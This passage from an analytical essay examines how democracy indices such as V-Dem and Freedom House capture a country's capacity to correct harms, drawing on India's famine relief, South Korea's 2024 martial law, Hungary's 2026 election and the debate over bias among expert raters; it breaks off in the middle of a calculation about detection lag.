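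When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3% more. Relief spending after floods followed the same pattern. High turnout and close competition between parties also made states more responsive, but state income had no detectable effect on how much relief a state provided.

Newspaper circulation could simply be a sign of a better-educated or better-organised population. Besley and Burgess answer this in two ways. First, they predicted circulation from who owned a state's newspapers, on the theory that readers trust party-owned papers less, and used the prediction in place of actual circulation. The effects became larger. This method works only if ownership has no other connection to relief, which is debatable, since a state where parties own many newspapers may also have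 unusual politics. Their second answer is more convincing. Only the circulation of newspapers in regional languages made a difference. These papers were more likely to report on a local drought and to reach the people it affected. If general social progress explained the result, the circulation of English and Hindi papers should have made a difference too.

The study gives fairly good evidence that an informed electorate gets help faster. It is weaker evidence about what the indices rate, because it measured newspaper readership rather than press freedom. The central government censored the Indian press during the Emergency of 1975–77, but it did so in every state at once, so $\beta_t$ absorbs most of the effect. A national press freedom score would also have missed the differences that Besley and Burgess found, since Kerala and Bihar had much the same legal freedoms but very different readerships.

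Droughts are also an easy case because hardly anyone powerful wants drought victims to go hungry. Famine relief therefore barely tests whether a society can enforce a decision against people who benefit from the harm. Corruption is a better test, and Besley and Burgess cite cross-country studies in which countries with freer media had less corruption. But corrupt governments have good reason to suppress the press, so the causation could easily run in the other direction.

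Lührmann and colleagues tested their accountability indices more directly, using a method called construct validation. If theory predicts that accountable governments achieve better results, a good measure of accountability should correlate with those results. They used infant mortality as the result and compared each country with itself over time, controlling for corruption and other factors. Infant mortality fell as accountability rose. When they used the World Bank's older measure of voice and accountability instead, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction to the one predicted. But when they included both measures in the same analysis, the relationship with their own index became much smaller, which they attribute partly to the close correlation between the two measures.

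This gives some support to the indices as measures of accountability, but infant mortality is only an indirect measure of correction. A vaccination campaign can save thousands of infants without anyone having noticed or reversed a mistake. A more direct test would take a sample of documented harms, measure how long each continued after the first credible report, and see whether countries with higher scores stopped them sooner. Robodebt would count against the scores, although one case is weak evidence.

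### Judging institutions before a crisis

V-Dem's two questions about investigations are hypothetical, because a low count of investigations, like a low count of harassed journalists, can result from either good behaviour or fear. But coders then have to guess the answers. Their best evidence is how the institutions behaved in the past, which may be a poor guide to a new kind of crisis.

South Korea provided a very hard test on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and soldiers entered the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 of its 300 members reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. People noticed the abuse immediately, lawmakers decided against it, and the president obeyed even though he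 stood to benefit from it.

The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered South Korea's score from 8.09 out of 10 for 2023 to 7.75 for 2024, and changed its category from full democracy to flawed democracy. V-Dem also moved the country from the category of liberal democracies to the less demanding one of electoral democracies, although its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index was about 0.6 in both years.

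An index of democracy should count it against a country when its president sends troops into parliament. But such an index combines how often leaders attempt abuses with how well other people stop them, and only the second is capacity to correct. In South Korea, the president tried to rule by force and parliament stopped him the same night, which reflected badly on the country's leadership but well on its capacity to correct.

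A single night would also have little effect on V-Dem's annual figures, because for most questions V-Dem averages a country's scores over the days of the year. If coders had given South Korea the lowest possible marks for those six hours and left the rest of 2024 unchanged, the annual average would have moved about 0.07% of the way from the normal marks to the lowest ones. Any larger change has to come from coders who revised their opinion of whole months, either because Yoon's conduct before December now looked worse to them or because they learned something about the institutions from the events.

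An earlier episode raises the same problem. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, lists South Korea among the countries that backslid between 2008 and 2016. Two methods put it on the list, but both rely on V-Dem scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In 2016 the National Assembly impeached President Park Geun-hye, and in 2017 the Constitutional Court removed her. The scores may have correctly recorded pressure on the media and civil liberties while the courts remained strong. But anyone who inferred from the decline that South Korea could no longer correct its leaders would have been wrong.

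Party politics makes the forecast harder. In December 2024 the opposition held a majority in the National Assembly, so it could have ended martial law without any votes from Yoon's party. A parliament with the same legal powers but a loyal majority might have hesitated. V-Dem's scores reflect this willingness to act as well as legal powers. The American score for legislative constraints dropped steeply during President Trump's first year back in office, KEYT reported, because his party controlled Congress, whose formal powers had not changed. Including willingness seems right, because the power to investigate corrects nothing unless legislators use it. But it means a score can fall or recover after one election, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the legislature has decayed or just has a majority loyal to the president for now.

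### Strong checks next to weak ones

Countries that do well on one form of accountability usually do well on the others. Lührmann and colleagues report correlations of 0.72 between vertical and horizontal accountability, 0.83 between vertical and diagonal, and 0.82 between horizontal and diagonal. A correlation of 0.72 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained ($1-0.72^2\approx0.48$), although people tend to treat the three as interchangeable because the correlations are high. The correlations also mostly reflect large differences between countries, so they don't show that the courts and the press decline together when a particular government attacks one of them.

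The exceptions are mostly countries with low accountability overall. In 2016 Bangladesh had weak horizontal accountability, but its diagonal accountability was close to the world average because of a relatively powerful civil society. Iran's horizontal accountability was high for a country with such limited freedoms, which Lührmann and colleagues attribute to comparatively strong oversight bodies. Iran's score is hard to interpret as a capacity to correct mistakes. Unelected clerics there can block an elected president, but a body that constrains the executive on behalf of a ruling elite may do nothing for a citizen whom the state has harmed, or may itself have caused the harm.

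V-Dem's *Political Accountability*, a summary of research on how the three forms of accountability develop, reports that high levels of vertical accountability appear before high levels of the others. Many countries therefore hold decent elections for some time while their auditors and courts are still weak. A score that gives elections a lot of weight will overstate these countries' capacity to correct mistakes.

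Lührmann and colleagues also combine the three forms into one overall index, which correlates with diagonal accountability at 0.97 but with horizontal accountability at only 0.88. In practice, the overall index comes close to measuring the media and civil society. It is the wrong index to watch for signs that a government is taking over the audit office.

Established democracies usually score high on all three indices, so a high score is less likely to obscure a low one. But Robodebt happened in an established democracy, and the indices don't score the tribunal or the ombudsman separately. The general claim that strength in one place doesn't obscure weakness in another is therefore the hardest of the three claims to defend.

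### Hungary's voters and the autocracy label

CIVICUS Lens' *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy* recounts that V-Dem had downgraded Hungary to an electoral autocracy, V-Dem's term for a country whose multiparty elections are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. On 12 April 2026, after sixteen years in power, Viktor Orbán lost one of these elections to Péter Magyar, a former Orbán loyalist who campaigned on the economy and government corruption. Orbán conceded before midnight (Mother Jones, 2026). Magyar's party won a parliamentary supermajority, which Orbán's party, Fidesz, had held for four consecutive terms.

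The European Conservative, a partisan outlet, argued in *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels’ False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) that Orbán's election defeat disproved critics' description of Hungary as an autocracy in which a change of government was impossible. The political scientist Adam Przeworski proposed a rule that supports a similar conclusion. He would count a country as a democracy if its legislature and executive are elected and an incumbent party has lost office, and date the democracy back to when the rules that allowed the defeat came into force. A reader commenting on the blog post *Democracy's Revival in Hungary* pointed out that by this rule Hungary was a democracy throughout the Orbán years, and took this as a sign that the rule doesn't always work.

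The post itself calls the argument "bunk". It says democracy comes in degrees, and that political scientists use the term competitive authoritarianism for systems with real elections in which one party has a large advantage but can still lose. Végh (2026) writes in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that Fidesz lost within the electoral system it had designed to keep itself in power. She thinks such regimes are more vulnerable than they look when the opposition adapts, cooperates and is ready to act when the government loses legitimacy. Observers quoted by The Irish Times (2026) called the swing "too big to rig", and Michigan Public's *Orbán's defeat is a win for democracy and a warning to Trump* (2026) reported that record turnout had overwhelmed Orbán's advantages.

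One government defeat after three victories is not evidence against a moderate tilt in the government's favour, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the opposition's underlying lead over the government varies randomly around zero from one election to the next, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. In a fair system, the opposition wins half the time. If biased media and electoral rules reduce its lead by the equivalent of five points, it wins only when its underlying lead is above five, which happens about 20% of the time. The opposition lost in 2014, 2018 and 2022 and won in 2026. The probability of that sequence is about 6% in the fair system ($0.5^4$) and about 10% in the tilted one ($0.8^3\times0.2$). The standard deviation and the size of the tilt are invented, and the calculation treats elections as independent, although voters' moods carry over between them.

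The opposition's win is evidence against a much larger handicap. If the handicap were fifteen points, the opposition would win fewer than one election in a hundred. Five months before the election, Kaufman made a stronger claim than V-Dem's, writing that democracy had "collapsed entirely" in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. For Hungary that now looks overstated, at least if it means that voters could no longer remove the government. V-Dem's label never implied this, so the election doesn't refute the label.

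The label is less useful as a guide to a country's capacity to correct its mistakes, because it covers such different countries. Kaufman's list of backsliding democracies that became electoral autocracies also includes Zambia, where voters removed the president in 2021, and Nicaragua, whose government jailed the main opposition candidates before that year's election. Popper's test easily separates these two cases, which V-Dem's category groups together.

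One successful election also doesn't mean that Hungary had been correcting its mistakes well. With a 20% chance of a change of government every four years, the average wait is twenty years, compared with eight in a fair system. In the meantime, the institutions that might have acted sooner were under attack. In 2023 the government set up a Sovereignty Protection Office, which CIVICUS Lens describes as a tool for investigating and harassing civil society groups and journalists. Low press scores were a warning about those years, regardless of how the later election turned out.

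Removing Orbán did not by itself repair the damage his government had done. Jones (2026), in *Orbán's overwhelming defeat is a huge victory for Hungary*, sees the new supermajority as a way to rebuild democracy, since Orbán had used his own to rewrite the constitution. But CSIS's *Hungary After Orbán* notes that comparatively few countries have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back again, and that many more have faltered in the attempt.

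## Whether the raters are biased

Andrew Little and Anne Meng, the political scientists who began the main dispute over expert ratings, accept that democracy has declined in Hungary. They doubt that it is declining around the world, because the evidence is mostly the judgement of experts who may have become gloomier. The same doubt applies to ratings of courts and newspapers. If experts' standards rise every year, the scores for these institutions will fall even where the institutions haven't changed.

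### Counting instead of asking

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked for indicators that need little judgement, meaning that several qualified people with the same information would reach the same answer. A president's share of the vote meets this standard, but whether an election was "free and fair" does not. V-Dem's coders typically differ from their colleagues' average by 20% to 25% of the scale.

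Leaders who attack democracy usually do so to stay in power, so Little and Meng started with election results. Governing parties lost a growing share of elections between 1980 and 2000, and that share has shown no clear trend since. The winner's share of the vote in presidential elections fell, as did the winning party's share of seats in parliament. On an index of whether several parties could legally compete, the world average rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and stayed there.

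Little and Meng found little decline outside elections either. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last legal term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, but such attempts did not become more frequent. The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng's average of twelve indicators, which excludes the ones on journalists, was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

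The expert ratings fell slightly over the same period. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), put the world average of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index at 0.531 in 2012 and 0.494 in 2022. A bias that lowered the average score by a further 0.004 each year would be enough to produce this entire fall of 0.037, and a bias that small is very hard to rule out.

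### Gloomier coders or subtler leaders

Little and Meng model two explanations for the gap. In the first, all coders receive a common shock, such as a growing stream of news about threats to democracy. If $\bar y_t$ is the average published score in year $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ the true average and $b_t$ the bias that all coders share, the change from one year to the next is

$$\Delta\bar y_t=\Delta\bar\theta_t+\Delta b_t$$

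A constant bias doesn't affect the trend, because $\Delta b_t$ is then zero. But a bias that grows or shrinks over the years looks exactly like real change, and V-Dem's measurement model can't correct for it if all coders share the change.

Coders might have become harsher for several reasons. Phones and social media make abuses easier to discover, so an expert may read about more of them even if leaders commit no more than before. Standards may have risen. Experts who worry about their own country may also tend to see the same pattern in the country they rate. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that coders who rated human rights had become harsher because the monitors whose reports they relied on had become better at finding abuses.

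The circumstantial evidence for a shift is fairly strong. *New York Times* articles mentioning democratic backsliding or erosion multiplied during the 2010s, and academic papers on the subject increased even faster, though there may have been more backsliding to write about. Another clue is Polity's odd scoring of the United States, which it lowered from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election and to 5 in 2020. That was the same score as Somalia and Haiti, and lower than the American score during racial segregation.

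In the second model, the expert coders' standards stay the same but leaders' methods change. A leader can attack democracy blatantly, such as by banning an opposition party, or subtly, such as by pressuring newspaper owners. The coders may notice subtle attacks, which don't show up in a count of banned parties. A move from blatant to subtle methods would therefore lower the ratings while the countable indicators stayed flat.

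Little and Meng consider two causes of such a move and find that neither fits well. One is that the penalty for undemocratic behaviour has risen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban is worth 10 to the leader and brings a penalty of 4 in protests and lost aid, while pressure on newspaper owners is worth 7 and brings a penalty of 2. The leader prefers the ban, which yields 6 rather than 5. If both penalties double, pressure becomes the better choice, yielding 3 rather than 2. But both options now yield less, so some leaders would give up such attacks, and backsliding should become rarer.

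The other possible cause is that leaders have become more skilled at subtle attacks. If pressure on the owners now has a benefit of 9 and still has a downside of 2, the leader switches to it for a net gain of 7, more than the ban ever yielded. In that case governing parties should be winning more elections, but they aren't.

This argument depends on governments being as popular as they used to be. In the earlier example of a tilted election, biased rules took five points from the opposition. If voters also became five points more hostile to whoever governs, the opposition would win as often as in a fair system, and the turnover rate would not show the tilt. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility but know of no evidence about it.

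### Errors in the countable data

*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) is the most detailed reply, written by ten scholars including Knutsen, Marquardt and V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg. It points out that "objective" data also depend on human judgement. For instance, someone has to decide which candidate represents the governing party when that party has split. Two people independently coded a sample of cases in the elections dataset that Little and Meng used. They agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on the least reliable question.

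China shows how averaging such indicators can go wrong. Data for China were available on only four of the twelve: the right to vote, term limits, rules of succession and rules for dismissing the leader. From 1982 to 2017 China had all four on paper, so its average was 1.00, even in 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. When Xi Jinping removed the term limits in 2018, the average fell to 0.75. This example is a bit unfair to Little and Meng, who had warned that their index summarises world trends and is not a score for individual countries. But a world average is calculated from country scores, and errors of this kind cancel out only if they are unrelated to the trend.

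Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of observations in the countable data lacked at least a quarter of the indicators. Countries with missing data were also more likely to be declining on V-Dem's index, especially over five years, so the worst cases tend to drop out of the world average. This is probably their most damaging finding about these data, but it relies on V-Dem's disputed scores to identify the declining countries.

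They add that a countable indicator can become less accurate over time. Researchers used to look for election fraud in the second digits of reported vote counts, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Once they had published the method, a careful official could randomise the digits. Likewise, a leader who knows that foreigners count banned parties and murdered journalists has a reason to suppress parties and journalists in other ways.

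### Looking for gloom in V-Dem's ratings

If coders had become more pessimistic in general, their ratings should have dropped in most countries and on most questions. According to Knutsen and colleagues, 32 countries declined significantly on the Electoral Democracy Index between 2012 and 2022, 11 improved significantly, and more than 100 did not change significantly. Where scores fell, the questions about censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society fell most often, while those about vote buying and the competence of election authorities fell least often. Experts answer all of these questions, so general pessimism would have had to affect some answers less than others. The country counts are weaker evidence than the differences between questions, because a uniform drop of 0.04 would usually be too small to be statistically significant in any one country.

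Another of their tests is weaker than it seems. They reasoned that a shared bias should make countries' scores move more in step, and found that yearly changes have become, if anything, more varied. But subtracting the same amount from every country's score leaves the spread of the changes unchanged and shifts only their average, and the dispute is about why the average moved.

Their third test uses the fact that V-Dem shows coders their earlier ratings each year and lets them revise them. A coder who had become stricter might decide that the old ratings were too generous. Between the 2019 and 2023 releases, coders changed fewer than 1.4% of their ratings on any of the questions behind the index, and the changes did not consistently lower the ratings. By 2023, they had changed fewer than 4% of their ratings from version 5.

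On the questions closest to correction capacity, coders also revised their past ratings in different directions. They slightly raised those for executive oversight and high court independence, and slightly lowered those for legislative investigations. Their ratings of government censorship and compliance with the high court showed no significant revision. All of this is evidence against a large change in standards, but it isn't decisive, because revising old answers takes effort and means admitting a mistake. A coder may therefore apply a stricter standard to new years and leave the old ratings alone.

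In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of the coders who worked on the 2024 update, about a fifth of the total, and registered most of their analyses in advance. Of those surveyed, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline further.

Marquardt and colleagues randomly varied the order of the questions to find out whether this gloom affects how coders see their main country of expertise. About half of the coders had to think about the world before they rated that country. On a scale where 0 means a substantial decline in democracy and 1 a substantial increase, these coders gave their country 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the others. The difference of 0.04 is in the direction Little and Meng would predict, but it could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a drop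 of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02).

The survey also asked about trends in restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with democracy. Coders who had first thought about the state of the world were more pessimistic about restaurants by 0.08, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their own subject separate from their general mood. The data do not establish this, because the effects on restaurants and on democracy did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment was also too small to detect a slight bias reliably, since a true effect of 0.05 would have had only about a one in three chance of reaching significance. Changing the order of two questions is also a mild treatment for people who have read about democratic backsliding for years.

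Marquardt and colleagues then compared the coders' views of the world with their ratings. Among coders of the same country, those with a darker view had recorded larger declines between 2012 and 2023. Marquardt and colleagues call this relationship small, which is true relative to the whole rating scale. On the questions behind the Liberal Democracy Index, moving from the darkest view to the brightest goes with a difference of 0.09 in the recorded change. The average coder stood at 0.18 on the scale from darkest to brightest, where 0.5 means "no change". The gap between 0.18 and 0.5 corresponds to a difference of $(0.5-0.18)\times0.09$, or about 0.03, in the recorded change. The average decline these coders recorded on the same questions was also about 0.03.

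If the coders' gloom had caused the whole relationship, it could account for roughly the entire average decline. It probably didn't, because the coders submitted their ratings before they took the survey, and someone who has just documented a decline at home may well conclude that the world is getting worse. Their ratings also tracked their view of their own country (0.16) more closely than their view of the world. Still, this result is less reassuring than the paper suggests, because the decline to be explained is as small as the effect.

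*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the American political scientists most absorbed in the topic are also the gloomiest about American democracy. It uses surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group to which most of the paper's authors belong. Experts who answered survey after survey rated American democracy about the same as those who answered once. In October 2022, experts who never used Twitter gave it 65 out of 100, those who used Twitter but rarely posted about democracy gave it 68, and those who posted about it at least weekly gave it 66.

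Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also asked 544 experts about V-Dem. The experts V-Dem had invited to code gave 12 of 13 countries higher average ratings than the other experts did, although few of the differences were significant. This is decent evidence that V-Dem doesn't attract the more pessimistic members of the profession. They acknowledge that it can't show whether the profession as a whole has become too pessimistic. Their surveys also began only in 2017, by which time any shift may already have happened.

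### Predicting the ratings from observable facts

Weitzel and colleagues found a way to estimate the ratings without the influence of the coders' mood. They collected 26 observable facts about each country, such as parties' shares of votes and seats, how many elections in a row it had held, and whether power had changed hands. They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict each index from these facts. They trained it only on years before 2000, when hardly anyone was writing about backsliding. Finally, they applied the model to the facts for 2000 to 2022 to estimate what the ratings would have been if the old relationship between facts and scores had continued.

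| Index (world average) | Peak since 2001 | 2022 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, published | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 | 0.037 |
| V-Dem, predicted | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 | 0.011 |
| Freedom House, published | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 | 0.060 |
| Freedom House, predicted | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 | 0.011 |

For V-Dem, the predicted decline starts five years later than the published one and is about 30% as large, which is within the method's margin of error. Weitzel and colleagues suggest that "stasis" describes the period better than backsliding does.

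The remaining 70% isn't necessarily bias. The method removes the effect of the coders' mood, but it assumes that the same facts mean what they did before 2000. If leaders have learned to weaken the press without abolishing elections, that assumption fails and the predictions are too optimistic. The predictions were more favorable than V-Dem's ratings for Hungary, India and Turkey, among others. This could be because the observable facts miss subtle attacks, or because coders overreacted to the countries that appear most often in articles about backsliding.

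The gap for Freedom House is larger and has a more ordinary explanation, a change in method. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions, began to publish more detailed scores and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. Its published scores began to fall while the predictions kept rising. Weitzel and colleagues found an earlier break in the early 1990s, after the departure of Raymond Gastil, who had rated every country alone for many years. They conclude that Freedom House's scores are probably not reliable for measuring change over time. The new method may well be better than the old one, but a series that joins the two mixes real changes in countries with changes in how Freedom House rated them.

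### Why elections might not have changed

Freedom House replies that Little and Meng looked for the decline in the wrong place. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia 2024) reports that Freedom House's scores for the electoral process have hardly changed since 2005 and even improved slightly for a time. The decline came from civil liberties, above all freedom of expression. Freedom House and Little and Meng therefore agree more about elections than the titles of their articles suggest.

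She uses Russia to show why counting attacks on journalists can mislead. The Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 31 killings there before 2010 and six afterwards, but independent Russian media now exist only abroad. In Nicaragua only two journalists were in prison when she wrote, but the government had closed 20 independent outlets in 2021 and seized newspapers' ink and paper. Freedom House gave the country 0 out of 4 for media freedom.

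Gorokhovskaia answers the charge of bias by saying that 72% of the analysts in 2022 lived outside the United States, and that a change in score requires evidence of a real event and its effects. The first point has limited value, since analysts in other countries read international news too. The evidence rule is more useful, but if journalists and activists document more abuses than they did twenty years ago, analysts will find more events that satisfy it, even if governments behave no worse.

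Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), replied that none of their critics had disputed the findings about elections or directly tested for a bias that grows over time. Both statements were fair, and the later survey of coders is only a partial test for such a bias. They also noted that V-Dem itself labels some variables as factual and others as expert judgements, and treats only the judgements as uncertain. They then asked why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they really have weakened rights. Their two possible answers are that leaders aren't attacking democracy more than they used to, or that they are and voters punish them for it.

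A third possibility, for correction capacity, is that some attacks have little to do with elections. A minister who keeps an auditor short of staff may only want to avoid an embarrassing report. Australian elections worked normally throughout Robodebt. Weitzel and colleagues argue that if curbs on the media never show up in election results or other observable facts, one may question how much those curbs matter. That argument is reasonable for a measure of electoral democracy, but poor for harms such as Flint's contaminated water, which can continue for years without deciding an election.

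Part of the dispute is about the word "objective". Crasnow (2025), a philosopher, separates three aspects of objectivity in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* and proposes a different understanding of the concept. An example in the reply by Knutsen and colleagues shows why such distinctions are needed. If the rule is to count a country as democratic when it has "democratic" in its name, everyone who applies it will get the same result, and North Korea will count as a democracy. Agreement between observers removes random error but not bias. Baron and colleagues point out that subjective measures have more room for bias, while objective ones may miss parts of erosion that are hard to measure. The work of courts, auditors and newspapers mostly belongs to those parts, so refusing to use expert judgement would leave much of it unmeasured.

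A shared mood among raters could explain most of the fall in the world average over ten years. But someone watching a single country for sudden damage can mostly ignore it. When the invented country's government filled the audit office with loyalists, its Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.07, which is far more than a drift of 0.004 a year.

The exception is gloom about only a few countries, for example because their politics fill the world's news. In 2026 the science news service idw reported that V-Dem had identified ten newly autocratizing countries, six of them in Europe and North America, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Coders encounter an unusual amount of alarmed commentary about these countries, but an expert would also have plenty of evidence of real change in them.

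### Ratings made after the crisis

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In democracy ratings, it can make an index look like a better warning system than it was.

Suppose that V-Dem scores a country at 0.70 for 2018, 0.69 for 2019 and 0.68 for 2020, publishing each score the following spring. In late 2021 the president dissolves the constitutional court. The coders remember small signs that they had dismissed, such as a strange appointment or a judge's resignation, and they mark down 2019 and 2020. The 2022 release gives the three scores as 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62. A researcher who uses that release to test an alarm that goes off when a score falls by 0.05 within two years will find that it would have gone off for 2020, well before the crisis. But the scores published before the crisis had fallen by only 0.02, so the alarm would not have gone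 off at the time.

Hindsight will also make false alarms look rarer than they were. When no crisis followed a worrying year, coders have no reason to lower its score and may even decide they had been too harsh. The index will therefore appear to predict more crises, with fewer false alarms, than it would have without hindsight.

The revised scores may be right. After a government falls, files and witnesses often reveal pressure on judges that nobody outside could have known about, so historians should prefer the later figures. These figures are misleading only as evidence of what people could have learned from the index in advance. South Korea's lower scores for 2024 may reflect the same kind of hindsight within a single year.

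Knutsen and colleagues found few revisions, which is reassuring, but less so than the figure of 1.4% suggests. In a dataset of 180 countries over 100 years, for example, the three years before a crisis in 30 countries make up 90 of 18,000 country-years, or 0.5%. Even if coders had revised every one of those ratings, the total would still be far below 1.4%. Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether the average revision in any given year differed from zero, which is a harder test to pass. But the average pools all countries, so a few sharp downgrades would barely move it. A proper test would look only at countries that later had a crisis. A study by Nils Weidmann, which Little and Meng mention, comes closer to this. He found no evidence that experts rate more pessimistically after particular events.

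Published scores can change even when no coder revises an answer. New coders rate past years knowing what came later. V-Dem also re-estimates all coders' thresholds and reliability with every release, which can shift old estimates slightly. For recent years, researchers can avoid these problems by using the release from that time, as Knutsen and colleagues did when they compared the 2019 and 2023 files. They can't do this for most of the twentieth century, which V-Dem's coders rated in retrospect.

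### Allies, partisans and paymasters

People have long suspected Freedom House, an American organisation, of rating American allies too generously. Weitzel and colleagues cite several studies of the politics behind its ratings. Diego Giannone argued in 2010 that ideology shaped the way Freedom House measures democracy, and Sarah Bush examined in 2017 how shared ideology gives its ratings their authority. Nils Steiner compared its scores with other indices in 2016 and found that countries with close ties to the United States did better on Freedom House's scale than on the others. This comparison shows that the raters differ, but not which of them is wrong. The other indices could be rating American allies too low, although it would be odd for several of them to make the same mistake.

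Favouritism of this kind does different damage from a shared mood. Let $a_i$ be a lasting favour towards country $i$, and $b_t$ the mood that affects all ratings in year $t$. The published score is then

$$y_{it}=\theta_{it}+a_i+b_t$$

Comparing two countries in the same year cancels $b_t$ but leaves the favouritism, so geopolitical favour distorts levels. Following a single country over time cancels $a_i$ but leaves the change in mood, so growing pessimism distorts trends. Hindsight also distorts trends, but only in countries that had a crisis, and mostly in the years just before it. Subtracting the average change in all countries from one country's change removes both $a_i$ and $b_t$. For example, a score that falls by 0.10 while the world average falls by 0.01 has fallen by 0.09 relative to the average.

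This correction fails if the favour itself changes. A country that breaks with Washington may lose its bonus, and its score will then fall even though its courts haven't changed. Party politics can have a similar effect. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared Bright Line Watch's experts with the American public on 30 democratic principles. The experts' assessments correlated at about 0.8 with those of Democratic voters throughout, while their agreement with Republican voters fell sharply between 2019 and 2021. Democratic voters may simply have judged more accurately in those years. But if experts do favour one party, even a constant bias will make the ratings rise or fall each time the presidency passes from one party to the other.

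V-Dem's coders did rather well in a similar check. Knutsen and colleagues report an earlier analysis of its corruption ratings, in which coders who favoured free markets did not rate free-market economies as less corrupt, and strong supporters of liberal democracy did not rate liberal countries more leniently. The analysis covered only corruption and these two kinds of sympathy, and did not test whether coders favour the party they vote for.

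Governments also pressure the raters. When Freedom House downgraded India from free to partly free in 2021, the Indian government publicly rejected the assessment. Such complaints probably do little harm to organisations based abroad, but cutting off their information is more effective. Gorokhovskaia says that censorship, digital controls and the arrest of activists raise doubts about the evidence available for each annual round.

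Political pressure on raters is likely to bias trends in the opposite direction from pessimism. As a country becomes more repressive, local experts have more reason to stop coding or to soften their answers, and experts abroad have less information. V-Dem keeps its coders' names secret, which reduces the danger, but a frightened coder may not trust that secrecy. The scores could then fall too slowly when the decline is fastest.

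Funding is another weak point. Lindberg acknowledges support from the Swedish Research Council, a private Swedish foundation and the University of Gothenburg. Freedom House, which rates the United States, long received most of its income from the US government, and it lost many of those grants when the Trump administration cut foreign aid in 2025. Funding can affect the ratings even if no funder asks for a better score. Freedom House's scores seem to have shifted when it hired more analysts around 2006, and losing analysts could shift them again. Even before the cuts, Gorokhovskaia wrote that limited resources made parts of the process less transparent than they should be.

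## Where the delay comes from

Detection lag is the time from an event that weakens an institution to the publication of a score that shows it. The publication calendar accounts for some of it. More comes from coders, who may wait to see how a government uses a new power, and from the arithmetic that turns their answers into an index and the index into a label such as "liberal democracy". Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015 are good cases for separating these causes, because both governments weakened their courts and public media through a series of laws with known dates.

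### The calendar

The scores that V-Dem released in 2026 describe each country as it stood on 31 December 2025. Our World in Data's *Clean elections index (central estimate)* (2026) dates the dataset 17 March 2026, 76 days later. The delay between an act and the first score that could reflect it is therefore 76 days plus the number of days left in the year. For an act of 20 January 2025 the delay was 421 days, almost 14 months, and for an act of 30 December it was 77 days. For acts spread evenly over the year, the delay averages about eight and a half months. If V-Dem ran two rounds a year and needed the same time to process each, the average would drop to five and a half months.

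Acts late in the year show up in the scores after a short wait, but only in part, because V-Dem averages most scores over the days of the year. Suppose coders date a fall of 0.30 in a court's score to 1 October. The lower score applies to only 92 of the 365 days, so the first release shows a fall of 0.08, and the other 0.22 appears a year later. For an act of 30 December, the first release would show less than 1% of the fall, and the full fall would take more than 14 months to appear, about as long as for an act in early January.

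This only happens if coders enter exact dates, and many probably don't. The web form's default date is 31 December, and V-Dem's processing appears to extend answers with that date back to 1 January, so a December act would count for the whole year.

### Waiting for the abuse

Coders can't answer some questions every year. Most of the eight indicators behind V-Dem's clean elections score concern a particular election, so V-Dem repeats the score until the next one. Hungary's parliament rewrote the election law in December 2011, roughly halving its seats and abolishing the second round of voting. The next election took place in April 2014. If V-Dem had followed its current publication schedule, it would have published the first clean elections score to reflect the new law in March 2015, 39 months after parliament passed it.

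V-Dem acknowledges that this limits how far a country's Electoral Democracy Index can fall between elections. There is no obvious remedy, because coders can't assess fraud in an election until it happens. The limit matters less for measuring correction capacity than for measuring democracy as a whole, because coders rate courts, auditors and censorship every year.

For courts, the longer delay comes from V-Dem's preference for practice over law. Coppedge and colleagues explain that where V-Dem measures both, its indices rely mainly on practice because they should reflect the real situation. That is sensible for a country whose good constitution is not followed in practice, but it delays the change in the indices when a government gives itself a power and only uses it later.

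Such governments dismantle checks on power through formally lawful measures, a practice Scheppele calls autocratic legalism in her 2018 paper *Autocratic Legalism*. She adapted the term from Javier Corrales's account of Venezuela, as she explains in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* on the IACL-AIDC Blog. In her view, the first sign of an autocratic legalist is an elected leader who uses legal reform to loosen the constitution's limits on the executive. By that standard, people should start to worry when the law passes. But V-Dem's coders rate how often the high court merely follows the government's wishes in important cases, and a newly packed court may not have decided any yet.

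A rough calculation shows how long a careful coder might wait. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the government has captured the court. An independent court would side with the government in half of the important cases and a captured one in 90% of them, so each ruling for the government multiplies the odds of capture by $0.9/0.5=1.8$. She needs five such rulings in a row before she is at least 80% sure:

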